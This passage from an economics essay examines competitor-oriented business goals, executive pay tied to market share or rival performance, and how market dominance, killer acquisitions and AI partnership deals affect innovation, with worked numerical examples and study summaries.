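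The profits were imaginary, and subjects who received figures about a rival may have assumed that they were supposed to use them. Only 10 of 84 subjects guessed the purpose of the experiment, but the others could still have made that assumption. An older experiment by David Messick and Warren Thorngate, which Armstrong and Collopy describe, paid real money. Two players each chose black or red. Each earned 8 points if both chose black and 5 if both chose red. If they chose differently, the red player earned 2 and the black player 1. Players who saw only their own earnings chose red about a third of the time. Those who also saw the other player's earnings chose red in almost 90% of the last 20 choices. Red is the better choice for anyone who expects the other player to choose it, so some of these choices were probably self-protection.

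### Twenty companies over half a century

Armstrong and Collopy also studied real companies, using interviews that the economist Robert Lanzillotti had conducted with officials at 20 of the largest US industrial companies. He spent about a week at each company between 1948 and 1951, and the companies' pricing goals were largely unchanged in a second round of interviews in 1956–57. Armstrong and a second expert scored those goals from 1 to 11. A company whose only goal was a high profit scored 1, one that put profit first but also wanted to keep its market share scored 4 or 6, and one that wanted only to increase its share scored 11. The second expert worked from a text with the profit figures removed, and the two experts' scores agreed closely.

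They then compared the scores with return on investment, here after-tax income divided by total assets. The rank correlation, which would be −1 if the most competitor-oriented company always earned the least, was negative in all five nine-year periods:

| Period | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 1938–1946 | −0.54 |
| 1947–1955 | −0.43 |
| 1956–1964 | −0.37 |
| 1965–1973 | −0.43 |
| 1974–1982 | −0.45 |

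All four companies whose only goal was profit (DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Alcoa) had survived as of 1994. Of the six whose only goal was market share, Goodyear and the grocery chain A&P survived, while Gulf, American Can, Swift and National Steel failed or were sold after financial trouble.

The sample is small. If goals had no effect on survival, there would still be about a 7% chance that all four failures were among the six share-seekers. Gulf also may not belong among the failures. Chevron bought it in the mid-1980s, but Gulf had earned 6.3% on its assets in the last period, more than Alcoa's 5.5%. If Gulf counts as a survivor, the chance rises to 17%.

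Differences between industries are a more serious problem. The profit-seekers made chemicals, electrical equipment and aluminium, while the share-seekers sold groceries, meat, cans, tyres, steel and oil. Armstrong and Collopy point out that the correlation was already strong before 1947, so poor results in the 1950s cannot have pushed companies into chasing share. But the correlation would also have appeared early if some industries earned less and tended to adopt share targets. They wrote that they could not think of a factor that might explain both, but industry seems an obvious candidate.

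Their table allows a rough check because it includes two pairs of direct competitors. From 1947 to 1964, A&P (which scored 11) earned more than Kroger (8). National Steel (11) did at least as well as US Steel (6) until 1973. In 1974–82, however, both share-seekers did much worse than their rivals, with A&P losing 2.9% a year on its assets while Kroger earned 4.6%. Perhaps pursuing share began to hurt their profits after 20 years, but two pairs are too few to tell.

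### Later tests

*Competitor-oriented Objectives* (Armstrong and Green, 2007) reviews a further decade of research. Its subtitle openly calls market share a myth, and Armstrong was judging his own earlier work. One study it cites followed the same 20 companies to 1997 and again found only negative correlations, from −0.28 to −0.73. That study used the same companies and scores, so it is not a replication.

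Other teams replicated the classroom result. Dennis Arnett and Shelby Hunt gave 365 business students a similar problem with four prices and told them that they owned the company, and 56% gave up profit to harm the competitor. *Debiasing competitive irrationality*, by Graf, König and colleagues (2012), tested ways of reducing the habit. *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, by Hafenbrädl and Woike, reports that 31% of that study's untrained subjects took the less profitable option, and that the best training reduced this only to 23%. Hafenbrädl and Woike ran their own experiments on an auction in which the two highest bidders both have to pay. Most people, including experienced managers, bid more than the prize was worth, but those who had already been through the same auction avoided overbidding again. Managers who have been through a price war may therefore be more careful than students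 who have not.

The evidence from real companies is more mixed. Rodney Shrader studied 176 entries into foreign markets by 70 young US high-technology manufacturers and scored each company by whether it stated an aim of industry leadership in its share prospectus. The more ambitious companies earned less on their foreign sales. But John Dawes found that competitor-oriented companies reported better results. Armstrong and Green object that his questionnaire also counted ordinary habits such as discussing rivals' strategies. Their objection is fair, though they cite studies that used a similar questionnaire when the results support their view. *Does It Pay to Compete Aggressively?* (Andrevski and Ferrier, 2019) examined 141 companies in personal computers, software-development tools and semiconductors, and found that competing aggressively brought higher profits to some companies and no benefit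 to others.

Most of these studies compare what managers knew or wanted, but the critics' claim is about reward, which fewer experiments test directly. S. K. Keil, David Reibstein and Dick Wittink had 54 employees of multinational companies set prices in a simulation. Those told to maximise profit earned more than those told to do the best they could, who mostly tried to raise their market share. Bönte and Galkin (2025), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Executive Compensation*, varied how subjects were paid in an online market with two sellers. Subjects whose pay depended on how they did against the other seller produced more than those whose pay depended only on their own results. This is the clearest evidence that the reward changes the decision, although the market was artificial.

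### Why owners might still reward market share

In 2004 General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch all told shareholders that market share was one factor in executives' pay. This is puzzling if chasing share reduces profit, because owners who want profit should then stop rewarding it. Ritz (2005), in *Strategic incentives for market share*, shows how such rewards can be rational for each company even when they are bad for all of them.

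In his model two companies sell the same product. Each owner first chooses a contract for a manager, the contracts become public, and then the managers choose how much to produce. A manager maximises

profit + γ × market share

where γ (gamma) is the weight that the contract puts on share. For a simple case, let the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost of a unit be 1, and let each extra unit of output lower the price by one unit of money. If the companies produce q₁ and q₂, each sale earns 1 − q₁ − q₂, so the first manager maximises

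(1 − q₁ − q₂)q₁ + γq₁/(q₁ + q₂)

The best output is the one at which producing slightly more no longer helps:

1 − 2q₁ − q₂ + γq₂/(q₁ + q₂)² = 0

If both managers have the same contract, both produce the same amount q. The condition becomes 1 − 3q + γ/(4q) = 0, and its solution is

q = [1 + √(1 + 3γ)]/6

Raising γ from 0 to 0.1 increases each company's output from 0.333 to 0.357 (7%) and cuts its profit from 0.111 to 0.102 (8%). Neither company gains market share, because both raise output by the same amount.

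Each owner would be better off if both contracts rewarded only profit, but neither can safely offer such a contract. The table shows one company's profit for each combination of contracts.

| | Rival rewards profit only | Rival also rewards share (γ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Company rewards profit only | 0.111 | 0.097 |
| Company also rewards share (γ = 0.1) | 0.117 | 0.102 |

An owner earns more by adding the share bonus whatever the rival does. Profit is 0.117 instead of 0.111 if the rival doesn't add one, and 0.102 instead of 0.097 if it does. This happens because the rival's manager can see the contract, expects the other firm to produce more, and cuts output to keep the price from collapsing. Both owners therefore add the bonus and earn 0.102 each, less than the 0.111 they would earn if neither did. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.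 If owners can choose any weight γ, both settle on about 0.25 and lose 21% of their profit.

The argument depends on managers knowing each other's contracts and on owners being unable to change them secretly later. Ritz also assumes that companies cut back when a rival expands. *A note on strategic delegation* (Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn, 2007) reports similar results when companies compete by setting prices instead.

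In experiments, people playing owners and managers have not behaved as this kind of theory predicts. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 2000), owners chose between a contract based on profit and one that added a bonus for sales, a measure closely related to market share. They chose the bonus in only 16% to 27% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment. They were right to avoid it, because managers who faced an aggressive rival produced 20 to 23 units instead of cutting output to 16, as the theory predicts, and this removed the advantage of being aggressive. According to *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019), later experiments give the theory more support when owners can pay managers more for a competitor's lower profit.

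Boards may reward market share for the simpler reason that they expect it to raise profit. When Armstrong and Collopy asked 102 marketing teachers and students what would happen to a company that made higher share its main goal, 57% expected its long-term profits to rise and 27% expected them to fall. A review of 48 studies found that a 1% larger share went with about 0.2% more profit on average. But a better product can raise both, so this doesn't show that buying share raises profit.

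### How much executive pay depends on rivals

Strategic Finance's *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations* reports that about 65% of companies have contracts that reward top managers for outperforming specified peer companies, up from 20% in 2006. It estimates that an average chief executive can earn roughly $7 million by doing so. These contracts often compare share prices rather than market shares, but they still give managers a reason to want their rivals to do badly.

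The incentive is weaker than those figures suggest. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, analysed more than 350,000 executive contracts at US public companies from 2006 to 2021. About 90% of the performance goals were absolute, such as a set level of earnings. Of the companies that used relative goals in 2021, roughly 40% compared themselves only with a broad index such as the S&P 500, in which a direct competitor has little weight. The researchers used these contracts in a model of competition between the companies and estimated that tying pay to relative performance raises consumers' gains by 0.1% a year and lowers profits by 0.1%.

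Managers seem to respond when their contracts name close rivals. Feichter, Moers and Timmermans (2022), in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Competitive Aggressiveness*, found that managers compete more often and in more complex ways when two companies name each other in their pay plans. The closest rivals are also the most likely to name each other, so the pay plans may not be the cause. Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans, in *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures*, found that companies published information that lowered their peers' share prices, especially when the chief executive stood to gain. The prices did not recover, which suggests that the information was true and helped investors.

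Boards appear to know that judging executives against rivals can start expensive fights between companies. Bloomfield, Marvao and Spagnolo, in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, studied companies that belonged to illegal cartels, whose members had agreed not to compete. These companies were more likely to judge their chief executives against rivals while the cartel lasted, and often stopped as soon as the authorities detected the cartel. The likely reason is that executives in a cartel cannot easily undercut the other members, so it is safe to reward them for beating those companies. Such pay may also discourage legal collaboration because, as ECGI's *There is value in collaboration* argues, a project that helps both companies also helps the peers a manager has to beat.

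### What customers gain and lose

In Ritz's model, customers benefit when managers are rewarded for market share. In the worked example, raising γ from 0 to 0.1 lowers the price and raises consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid and what they do pay, by about 14%. Buyers gain 0.032, while the two companies together lose 0.018. Consumer surplus rises by 34.6% with the weights that owners would freely choose. Critics who argue that this reward harms the public therefore have to identify a harm that the model leaves out.

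The rival might close. A monopolist in the same market would produce 0.5, and consumer surplus would fall from 0.222 to 0.125. Customers would lose 0.097 a year, so one year of monopoly would cancel the gains from about three years of the lower prices. The bonus would also no longer keep the price down, because a manager who already has the whole market cannot gain more share. Uber's early fares raised the same concern, and in both cases the harm depends on newcomers being unable to enter once prices rise.

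Quality may also suffer. Linda Hellofs and Robert Jacobson used five years of consumer surveys covering 85 companies. Armstrong and Green report that in this study, opinions of a product's quality fell on average after it gained market share. Some buyers may value a brand less just because everyone has it. For a product with network effects, gains in share could instead raise opinions of its quality.

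Companies might also direct their research at matching rivals instead of making something new. In a survey of 194 manufacturers, Bryan Lukas and O. C. Ferrell found that those most focused on competitors produced more imitations and fewer products that were new to the world. In a management game with 240 marketing students, players competed for market share by selling similar products and passed up profitable chances to be different. The survey cannot establish whether focusing on competitors leads to imitation, since a company with few ideas of its own has good reason to watch its competitors. The game avoids that problem, but its players were students who had no research to manage.

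### Work that the reward leaves out

Neglected quality is an example of a problem that the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991. In their multitask model, an employee has several duties, and the employer can measure only some of them. Incentive pay makes the employee work harder, but it also changes how the employee divides attention between the duties.

A simplified version has a manager who spends s hours a week on raising market share and t hours on safety. Out of professional pride, the manager values an hour of either at $30. The work is tiring, and one more hour on a task carries a personal cost, in dollars, equal to the hours already spent on it plus half the hours spent on the other task. The company can measure share but not safety, so it pays a bonus of b dollars for each hour's worth of progress on share. The manager adds hours to each task until the cost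 of another hour equals its reward:

s + t/2 = 30 + b

t + s/2 = 30

| Bonus (b) | Hours on share (s) | Hours on safety (t) |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 |
| $15 | 40 | 10 |
| $30 | 60 | 0 |

The manager cares about safety just as much in the last row as in the first, but has no energy left for it. Total hours rise from 40 to 60 and market share grows, so a board that looks only at what it can measure will think the bonus has worked. The $15 bonus adds 20 hours of work on market share and removes 10 hours of work on safety. If an hour of safety work is worth more than two hours of work on market share, the company is worse off even before counting the cost of the bonus.

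The result depends on the two tasks competing for the same energy. If work on safety also won customers, or if effort on one task did not make the other more tiring, a bonus for market share would do less damage or none. When the tasks compete, the best policy may be to pay no bonus at all. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and their staff respond strongly to incentives.

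A bonus for profit has the same flaw if safety doesn't affect this year's profit. Union Carbide was one of the four companies in Armstrong and Collopy's study that had profit as their only goal and survived. In 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a company in which Union Carbide held a majority stake, leaked toxic gas and killed thousands of people. A company's survival is a poor measure of how its goals affect everyone else, although interviews about pricing from the 1950s can't establish whether Union Carbide's goals had anything to do with the disaster.

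*Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) explains that Holmström and Milgrom also suggest designing jobs so that each worker has tasks the employer can measure about equally well. A company could pay its sales managers for results and give safety work to separate staff on fixed salaries, who would lose no pay by spending time on it. Those staff would still need the power to delay a product, because the managers they would otherwise have to persuade would lose part of their bonus by waiting.

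## Whether dominant firms innovate more or less

A dominant company can usually spend more on research than its rivals, but it also has more to lose from an invention that replaces its own product. Economists have disagreed since the 1940s about which matters more. Defenders of dominance, including Thiel, point to the larger research budget, while critics point to the incentive to protect existing products.

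### One project and two possible owners

Suppose a dominant company (the incumbent) earns $7 million from its old product. A startup has a half-finished new product that would cost another $2 million to complete. If the incumbent owned the new product and completed it, its earnings would rise to $8 million. If the startup completes it, the two companies compete, the startup earns $4 million, and the incumbent's earnings fall to $3.5 million. The table shows what each company ends up with, before the incumbent pays anything for the project.

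| Outcome | Incumbent | Startup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup completes the product | 3.5 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5.5 |
| Incumbent owns and completes it | 8 − 2 = 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Incumbent owns and shelves it | 7 | 0 | 7 |

A startup would develop a new product if it could spend 2 to earn 4. An incumbent would not if the same product raised its profit by only 1, because most of the product's earnings would replace income the incumbent already had. Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and economists call it the replacement effect. It can occur even when the incumbent is neither lazy nor short of ideas.

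The incumbent would still like to own the project. It earns 7 if nobody completes the product and 3.5 if the startup does, so it would pay up to 3.5 to buy the project and shelve it. The startup would accept anything above 2. At a price of 2.75, both companies are better off, but customers lose the new product and the lower prices that competition would have brought. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained this motive, called pre-emption, in 1982. One company alone tends to earn more than two competitors earn together, so the incumbent gains more from keeping the newcomer out than the newcomer gains from getting in, and can usually outbid it.

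Pre-emption can also make an incumbent innovate. If the startup refuses to sell, but the incumbent can complete and patent the same product first, the incumbent will do so, because its profit is 6 if it finishes first and 3.5 if the startup does. Without the threat of a rival, it would have ignored the project.

Small changes in the numbers alter the result. If the incumbent could complete the product for 0.8, the extra profit of 1 would justify the cost. If the old product's patent were about to expire, reducing its profit to 5, the new product would add 3 and again be worth completing. Shelving is therefore most likely when the new product is a close substitute for the old one and the old one's profits are secure.

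Google's slow start with chatbots fits Arrow's account. Its researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, but Google did not open a chatbot to the public until March 2023, about four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had a very profitable search business that a chatbot might replace. It also had reason to worry about publishing false answers under its own name, so the delay does not prove that the replacement effect was the cause.

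### Schumpeter's defence of monopoly profit

Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large companies with market power do much of an economy's innovating, and that they take the risk because they hope to earn monopoly profits. The example also illustrates his argument, since the startup spends 2 because it expects to earn 4. If imitators could copy the product at once and push its profit down to 1, the startup would give up and nobody would make the product.

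Arrow and Schumpeter can both be right, because Schumpeter was writing about the profit a company hopes to earn from a new product, and Arrow about the profit it already earns from an old one. The prospect of dominance can therefore encourage research even if dominance itself discourages it. Longer protection from competition makes dominance more profitable, but it also lengthens the time in which the dominant company has little reason to replace its own product.

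Schumpeter's followers also point out that outside funding for research is hard to get, since lenders can rarely judge whether an idea will work. A monopolist can pay for research out of its own profits and wait years for results. Arrow's argument does not rebut this point, and its supporters usually cite AT&T, whose laboratories produced the transistor.

### The inverted U

In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to combine the two ideas in a single model. Like Arrow, they assume that a company's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit after innovating and its profit now. They then ask how tougher competition changes that difference for companies in different positions. The invented profits below show the mechanism in an industry with two companies.

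| | Mild competition | Tough competition |
|---|---|---|
| Profit of each company when they are level | 3 | 1 |
| Profit of a company one step ahead | 6 | 5 |
| Profit of a company one step behind | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead | 3 | 4 |
| Gain from catching up | 3 | 1 |

When the companies are level, tougher competition makes innovation more attractive because staying level becomes less profitable. This is the escape-competition effect. But tougher competition gives a company that has fallen behind less reason to innovate, because it would face that competition if it caught up. The researchers call this discouragement effect Schumpeterian because competition reduces the reward for inventing.

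Competition also changes how many industries are level. When competition is mild, level companies have little reason to innovate, so they stay level for a long time, and more competition would stimulate them. When it is tough, one company soon pulls ahead and the follower is discouraged from innovating. Innovation therefore rises with competition at first and later falls, forming an upside-down U. The model assumes that a company one step ahead gains nothing by moving further ahead, because its follower can then copy the older technology. This assumption implies that leaders stop innovating, so the model cannot be evidence for that view.

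The original evidence came from 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, between 1973 and 1994. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by an industry's average profit margin after subtracting the cost of capital, with a smaller margin meaning more competition. Innovation peaked at a margin of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample.

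Innovation can itself affect competition, for instance when an inventive company drives out its rivals. To account for this, the researchers used changes in competition that came from government policy, such as the Thatcher government's privatizations and the European single market, and still found an inverted U. They found one again when they measured innovation by research spending instead of patents, but it was not statistically significant, partly because few British companies published their research spending before 1990.

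Studies of US manufacturing found no such curve. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, used exchange-rate movements as an outside source of changes in competition and found that innovation fell slightly as competition rose. He suggests that British companies were technologically closer to one another than American ones, so more of them had a close rival to get ahead of, and finds some support for this in the data. But Correa and colleagues, using more than two decades of data, found faster technological progress in the more competitive industries. Both studies cover US manufacturing, so differences between countries can't easily explain why their results conflict.

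*Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”* (Gelman, 2025) re-examines the British data used by Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt and their colleagues. The statistician Andrew Gelman found that the original curves fitted poorly where innovation declines. He tried a more flexible curve and still found an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that innovation first rises with competition and then falls. That probability assumes the curve has the same shape in every industry, from leather to computers. He did not test whether the result holds if competition affects patents only after a delay, although research usually takes years.

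The inverted U is a weak guide to dominant technology companies. In Gelman's charts, the industries' average margins run from roughly zero to 15%, so the data contain nothing like a monopoly. An industry average can also hide one very profitable company among many struggling ones. The model is more useful for showing that competition affects level rivals and distant followers differently, so a count of competitors is of little use without knowing how far apart they are.

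### What happened when the government restrained Bell

Court cases offer better evidence about a single dominant company, because they change its position from outside. In the 1950s the Bell System, the group of companies AT&T controlled, provided 85% of local and 98% of long-distance telephone facilities in the US. Its manufacturing company, Western Electric, had more than 90% of the telecommunications equipment market, and its laboratories were among the most inventive in the world.

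The government sued in 1949 to split up Bell. They settled in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-approved agreement that left Bell whole but made it license all its existing patents for free. These 7,820 patents were 1.3% of all US patents then in force. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2017), Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues compared how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that Bell did not own. The decree raised citations to Bell's patents by 17% over the first five years. The increase was 32% among startups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies, which had probably found it easier to negotiate licences before the decree.

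All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. About 58% of Bell's patents were mainly useful in other industries, where Bell did not compete. In telecommunications, Bell's local telephone companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a competitor could use Bell's technology for free and still have no way to reach customers.

After Bell had to license its patents for free, its own follow-on patenting fell, but by less than other companies' patenting rose. Schumpeter might have expected free licensing to make Bell stop inventing. But regulators set the return Bell could earn, so it had less to lose from giving up its patents than an ordinary company would. The decree also applied to patents that already existed. If companies came to expect such orders, they might do less research.

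A second lawsuit broke up Bell in 1984, separating its local telephone companies from the rest. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared patents in telecommunications with patents in similar technologies where Bell had not been active. Telecommunications patents by US inventors rose by 19% (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%) relative to the comparison group, or about 1,065 more a year. Bell's successors filed about 24% fewer patents, or roughly 107 fewer a year, but produced as many top inventions as before. Research spending in the industry also rose, so the extra patents did not merely reflect a greater tendency to patent inventions.

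Watzinger and Schnitzer found a similar pattern after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, when patenting in oil technologies rose by 14.9%. Bell had controlled the local telephone network and Standard Oil had controlled oil transport, both of which their competitors needed. The results are therefore evidence against letting a company use such control to shut out rivals, but they are less informative about companies that are merely large.

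They also weaken the defence based on AT&T's laboratories. AT&T's invention of the transistor shows that a monopolist can do outstanding research, but the industry as a whole patented more after the monopoly ended. An investor or historian who looks only at the dominant company's inventions will miss those that other companies would have made without the monopoly.

### Buying a rival's drug and shelving it

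An incumbent can prevent inventions by buying rivals. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) gives the example of Questcor, whose drug Acthar had a monopoly among treatments of its kind for infantile spasms and other rare conditions. In 2013 Questcor bought the US rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

The researchers followed more than 16,000 drug projects from over 4,000 companies to find out how common this is. Drugs suit such a study because researchers can track their progress through trials no matter who owns them. An acquisition counted as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug, or a drug project, that treated the same type of disease in the same way. Projects bought in overlapping acquisitions were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than other acquired projects. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed at similar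 rates.

The drop was concentrated in markets with few competing drugs and among buyers whose own patents had many years left to run, where the replacement effect should be strongest. Innocent explanations fit the data less well. If buyers had simply picked the best of several drugs and dropped the rest, the pattern should have disappeared among startups with only one drug, but it did not. Buyers who wanted the scientists instead of the drug would presumably have kept them, but only 22% of the inventors ended up working for the buyer. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the size at which companies have to notify the authorities, while other deals did not.

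From these patterns Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample, or 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions, meaning that the buyer bought a project to stop it. They inferred this from how many more overlapping projects ended than expected, because they could not observe the buyers' intentions. If killer acquisitions stopped harming development, the industry would develop over 4% more of its projects. The researchers do not conclude that society would be better off without such deals, because the chance of being bought may encourage people to start new projects.

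### Acquisitions by large technology companies

Florian Ederer, with Seibel and Simcoe, later asked the same question about technology. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (2025) covers about 1,200 startup purchases by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm.

About a third of the startups had at least one patent, ranging from 17% of Facebook's purchases to 70% of Qualcomm's. Startups with patents usually worked in fields where the buyer already held some. For example, when Intel first bought a startup in a given field, it already had patents there in 167 of 177 cases. Buyers often went on to make further acquisitions in the same field.

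Patenting in a field usually rose before the first acquisition, so buyers were entering fields that were already growing. The growth continued only in fields where more acquisitions followed. Relative to similar fields with no acquisitions, patenting did not change significantly after a lone acquisition, and it did not increase after the last acquisition in a series. These results give little support to the idea that acquisitions generally shut down a field, but they don't show that acquisitions speed up its growth.

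The startups' patents became more influential. After an acquisition, they received about 1.1 more citations a year than comparable patents, compared with an average of 0.8 for all patents in the sample. The increase was still 0.85 excluding citations by the buyer. The increase was smaller when the buyer kept more of the startup's staff, perhaps because people who leave take ideas to other companies.

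Almost 40% of the acquired staff left within a year, and more than half left within three years. At most of the buyers, employees hired in the usual way at the same time were much more likely to stay. A company that buys another for its talent can therefore lose many of those people to the rest of the industry.

The drug result is therefore no basis for assuming that 5% to 7% of technology deals are killer acquisitions. But Cunningham and colleagues could see whether a drug was still in development, whereas Ederer and colleagues counted patent citations, which can rise even if the buyer closes the product. For example, if a competitor hires most of a startup's engineers, the startup's old patents may become widely cited after its app has disappeared. The patent results also exclude the two-thirds of startups without patents, including most of those bought by Facebook, Google and Amazon. Ederer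 and colleagues also acknowledge that buyers may know better than outsiders which patents are about to become important.

Rivals can also fail for lack of funding before anyone buys them. Investors use the term "kill zone" for the area around a dominant platform where they will not fund startups because they expect the platform to copy or buy them. Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales modelled how this could happen when switching between platforms is difficult. If early adopters expect the incumbent to buy a new app and add its features, they have no reason to switch to the app now. The app then gains few users, so the incumbent can buy it cheaply, and investors have less reason to fund the next one.

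Ederer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Ginger Zhe Jin, Mario Leccese and Liad Wagman, who found no sign that purchases by Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft discouraged other buyers from acquiring companies in the same category. This counts against a general kill zone, but continued interest from buyers does not prove that founders keep starting companies that challenge the platforms directly. Founders might instead start companies whose products complement the platforms, which would mainly affect which technologies get made, rather than how many.

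### The hope of being bought

Suppose coming up with the startup's idea in the example costs 2.3, before the further 2 to complete the product. A founder who cannot sell the company expects a profit of 2 from completing the product, which is less than 2.3, so the company never starts. A founder who can sell for 2.75 goes ahead. If the incumbent buys every such startup and shelves its product, customers gain nothing. But if only half the startups receive an offer, the other half complete their products, and the average return is 2.375, which is still enough to attract founders. A ban on acquisitions would then prevent the shelving, but customers would also lose the completed products because founders would no longer start these companies.

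Estimating which effect is larger requires a model of the whole economy. The economists Christian Fons-Rosen, Pau Roldan-Blanco and Tom Schmitz built one and fitted it to US data on acquisitions and patents. In *The Effects of Startup Acquisitions on Innovation and Economic Growth* (2022), they calculated that a ban on buying startups would raise annual economic growth by 0.03 percentage points. In May 2024, using a new dataset and a revised model that also allowed companies to buy startups outside their own line of business, they instead found that a ban would lower growth by the same amount, from 2% to 1.97%.

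In the 2024 version, a ban reduces the number of new startups by 16.8%. Established companies do slightly more research of their own, since fewer startups threaten to displace them, and a larger share of startup ideas reaches the market. These gains do not quite offset the drop in new startups. The researchers also found that the average acquisition had almost no effect on citations to a startup's patents, but citations fell when the buyer was in the same industry. The same-industry result fits the drug evidence better than the average for large technology companies does.

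The result depends heavily on how much buyers pay. The model assumes they pay a premium of 49% over what the startup is worth on its own. In the example, paying 2.75 for a project worth 2 to the startup is a premium of 37.5%. If the premium were above 90%, a ban would raise growth, because incumbents would no longer face such expensive threats and would have more reason to invest in their own products. A ban might therefore help in industries where buyers pay very high premiums and do harm elsewhere.

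In the latest version, from 2026, Roldan-Blanco and colleagues reported that banning only killer acquisitions would bring almost no benefit once founders and incumbents had adjusted. They found that a tax on all startup acquisitions high enough to cut their number by more than half would raise welfare by the equivalent of 0.48% more consumption. The three versions reach such different policy conclusions that nobody seems to know the overall effect precisely yet. In all three, restricting acquisitions reduces the number of startups, which counts against the critics of acquisitions, but also leads established companies to do more research themselves, which counts against the defenders.

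### How AI deals compare

Large technology companies have mostly gained access to leading AI developers without buying them. One method is a cloud partnership, in which a company that rents out computing power invests in an AI developer, and the developer agrees to use that company's data centres. The main examples are Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

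FTC staff published a report on these three partnerships in January 2025. The cloud companies had obtained large financial stakes, along with some rights to be consulted, exercise control or exclude others. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for a developer to change suppliers, give the cloud company sensitive information about a competitor, and limit other companies' access to computing power and engineers. They did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

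An investor in a cloud partnership has less reason to shelve a startup's product than an acquirer does, and much less power to do so. If the incumbent in the example owned 20% of the startup, it would receive 0.4 from the startup's profit of 2, raising its total from 3.5 to 3.9. It would still prefer the 7 it could earn if nobody completed the product, but a minority shareholder usually can't order a company to stop. Whether a partnership resembles an acquisition therefore depends mainly on how much control the investor has.

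The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applied this test to Microsoft and OpenAI. It decided in March 2025 that it could not review their partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The decision was not a finding that the partnership was harmless to competition.

Developers have since become less dependent on a single investor. In October 2025 a new agreement ended Microsoft's right to be offered OpenAI's computing contracts first, and a month later Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, which already had Amazon and Google as partners. A developer with several suppliers can resist pressure from any one of them, but it may still depend on them as a group, as Anthropic does for its sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces.

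The other method is a licence-and-hire deal. A large company pays to license a startup's technology and hires its founders and many of its engineers, but the startup continues to exist. In March 2024 Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, the maker of the chatbot Pi, and hired most of its staff. In September the CMA ruled that hiring a team and licensing its technology could together count as a merger under UK law, but it cleared the deal because Inflection had been too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

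In the United States, companies have to notify the authorities of large purchases of shares or assets, but usually not of hiring people or taking a non-exclusive licence. Such a deal can still have the same effect as shelving. Suppose the incumbent hires the startup's engineers, and replacing them raises the cost of completing the product from 2 to 5. The startup still owns its idea, but it would have to spend 5 to earn 4, so it abandons the product.

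The best-known cases do not follow that pattern closely. In July 2025 Google paid a reported $2.4 billion to license technology from Windsurf, which made an AI tool for programmers, and to hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. OpenAI had been planning to buy Windsurf, so the deal kept those people from a rival. But within days another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf, including most of its employees, and kept selling the product.

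Nvidia's agreement with Groq in December 2025 looks more like the example, because Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips and Groq designed a competing chip. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, and hired its founder and other leaders. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a product that used Groq's design, so it had not licensed the technology to keep it off the market. Customers may have gained a better chip sooner than Groq could have supplied one, but they lost the chance that Groq's original team would build it in competition with Nvidia and force down the price.

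Founders and investors can still hope to be bought, since these deals reward them about as much as a sale would, but ordinary employees may receive less. Many of Windsurf's staff would have received little from the Google deal alone, and all of them got a share only because Cognition bought the company. If engineers come to expect that founders can leave with most of the money, startups will have to pay more to recruit them.

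The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said in January 2026 that the agency would look at whether companies were using licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. The drug study suggests that such an inquiry should measure whether startups' products are discontinued more often when they compete with the buyer's. This will be harder to see with AI than with drugs, because an AI product can stay on sale for years after the people who would have improved it have left.

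## How rewards steer research toward some technologies

In the 2010s, Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) uses this comparison in *Distorted Innovation* to ask whether profit draws scientists into the right fields. He expects companies and scientists to be better than governments at trying out new ideas, but thinks some features of markets systematically pull research in the wrong direction.

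### Two technologies and a fixed number of scientists

Acemoglu's model has two technologies that serve similar purposes, such as preventing a disease and curing it. A fixed number of scientists divide themselves between the two fields. Each scientist owns what he or she invents, and therefore chooses the field where an invention earns more profit. New ideas in field 1 arrive at the rate

dN₁/dt = η₁ × N₁^((1+δ)/2) × N₂^((1−δ)/2) × S₁

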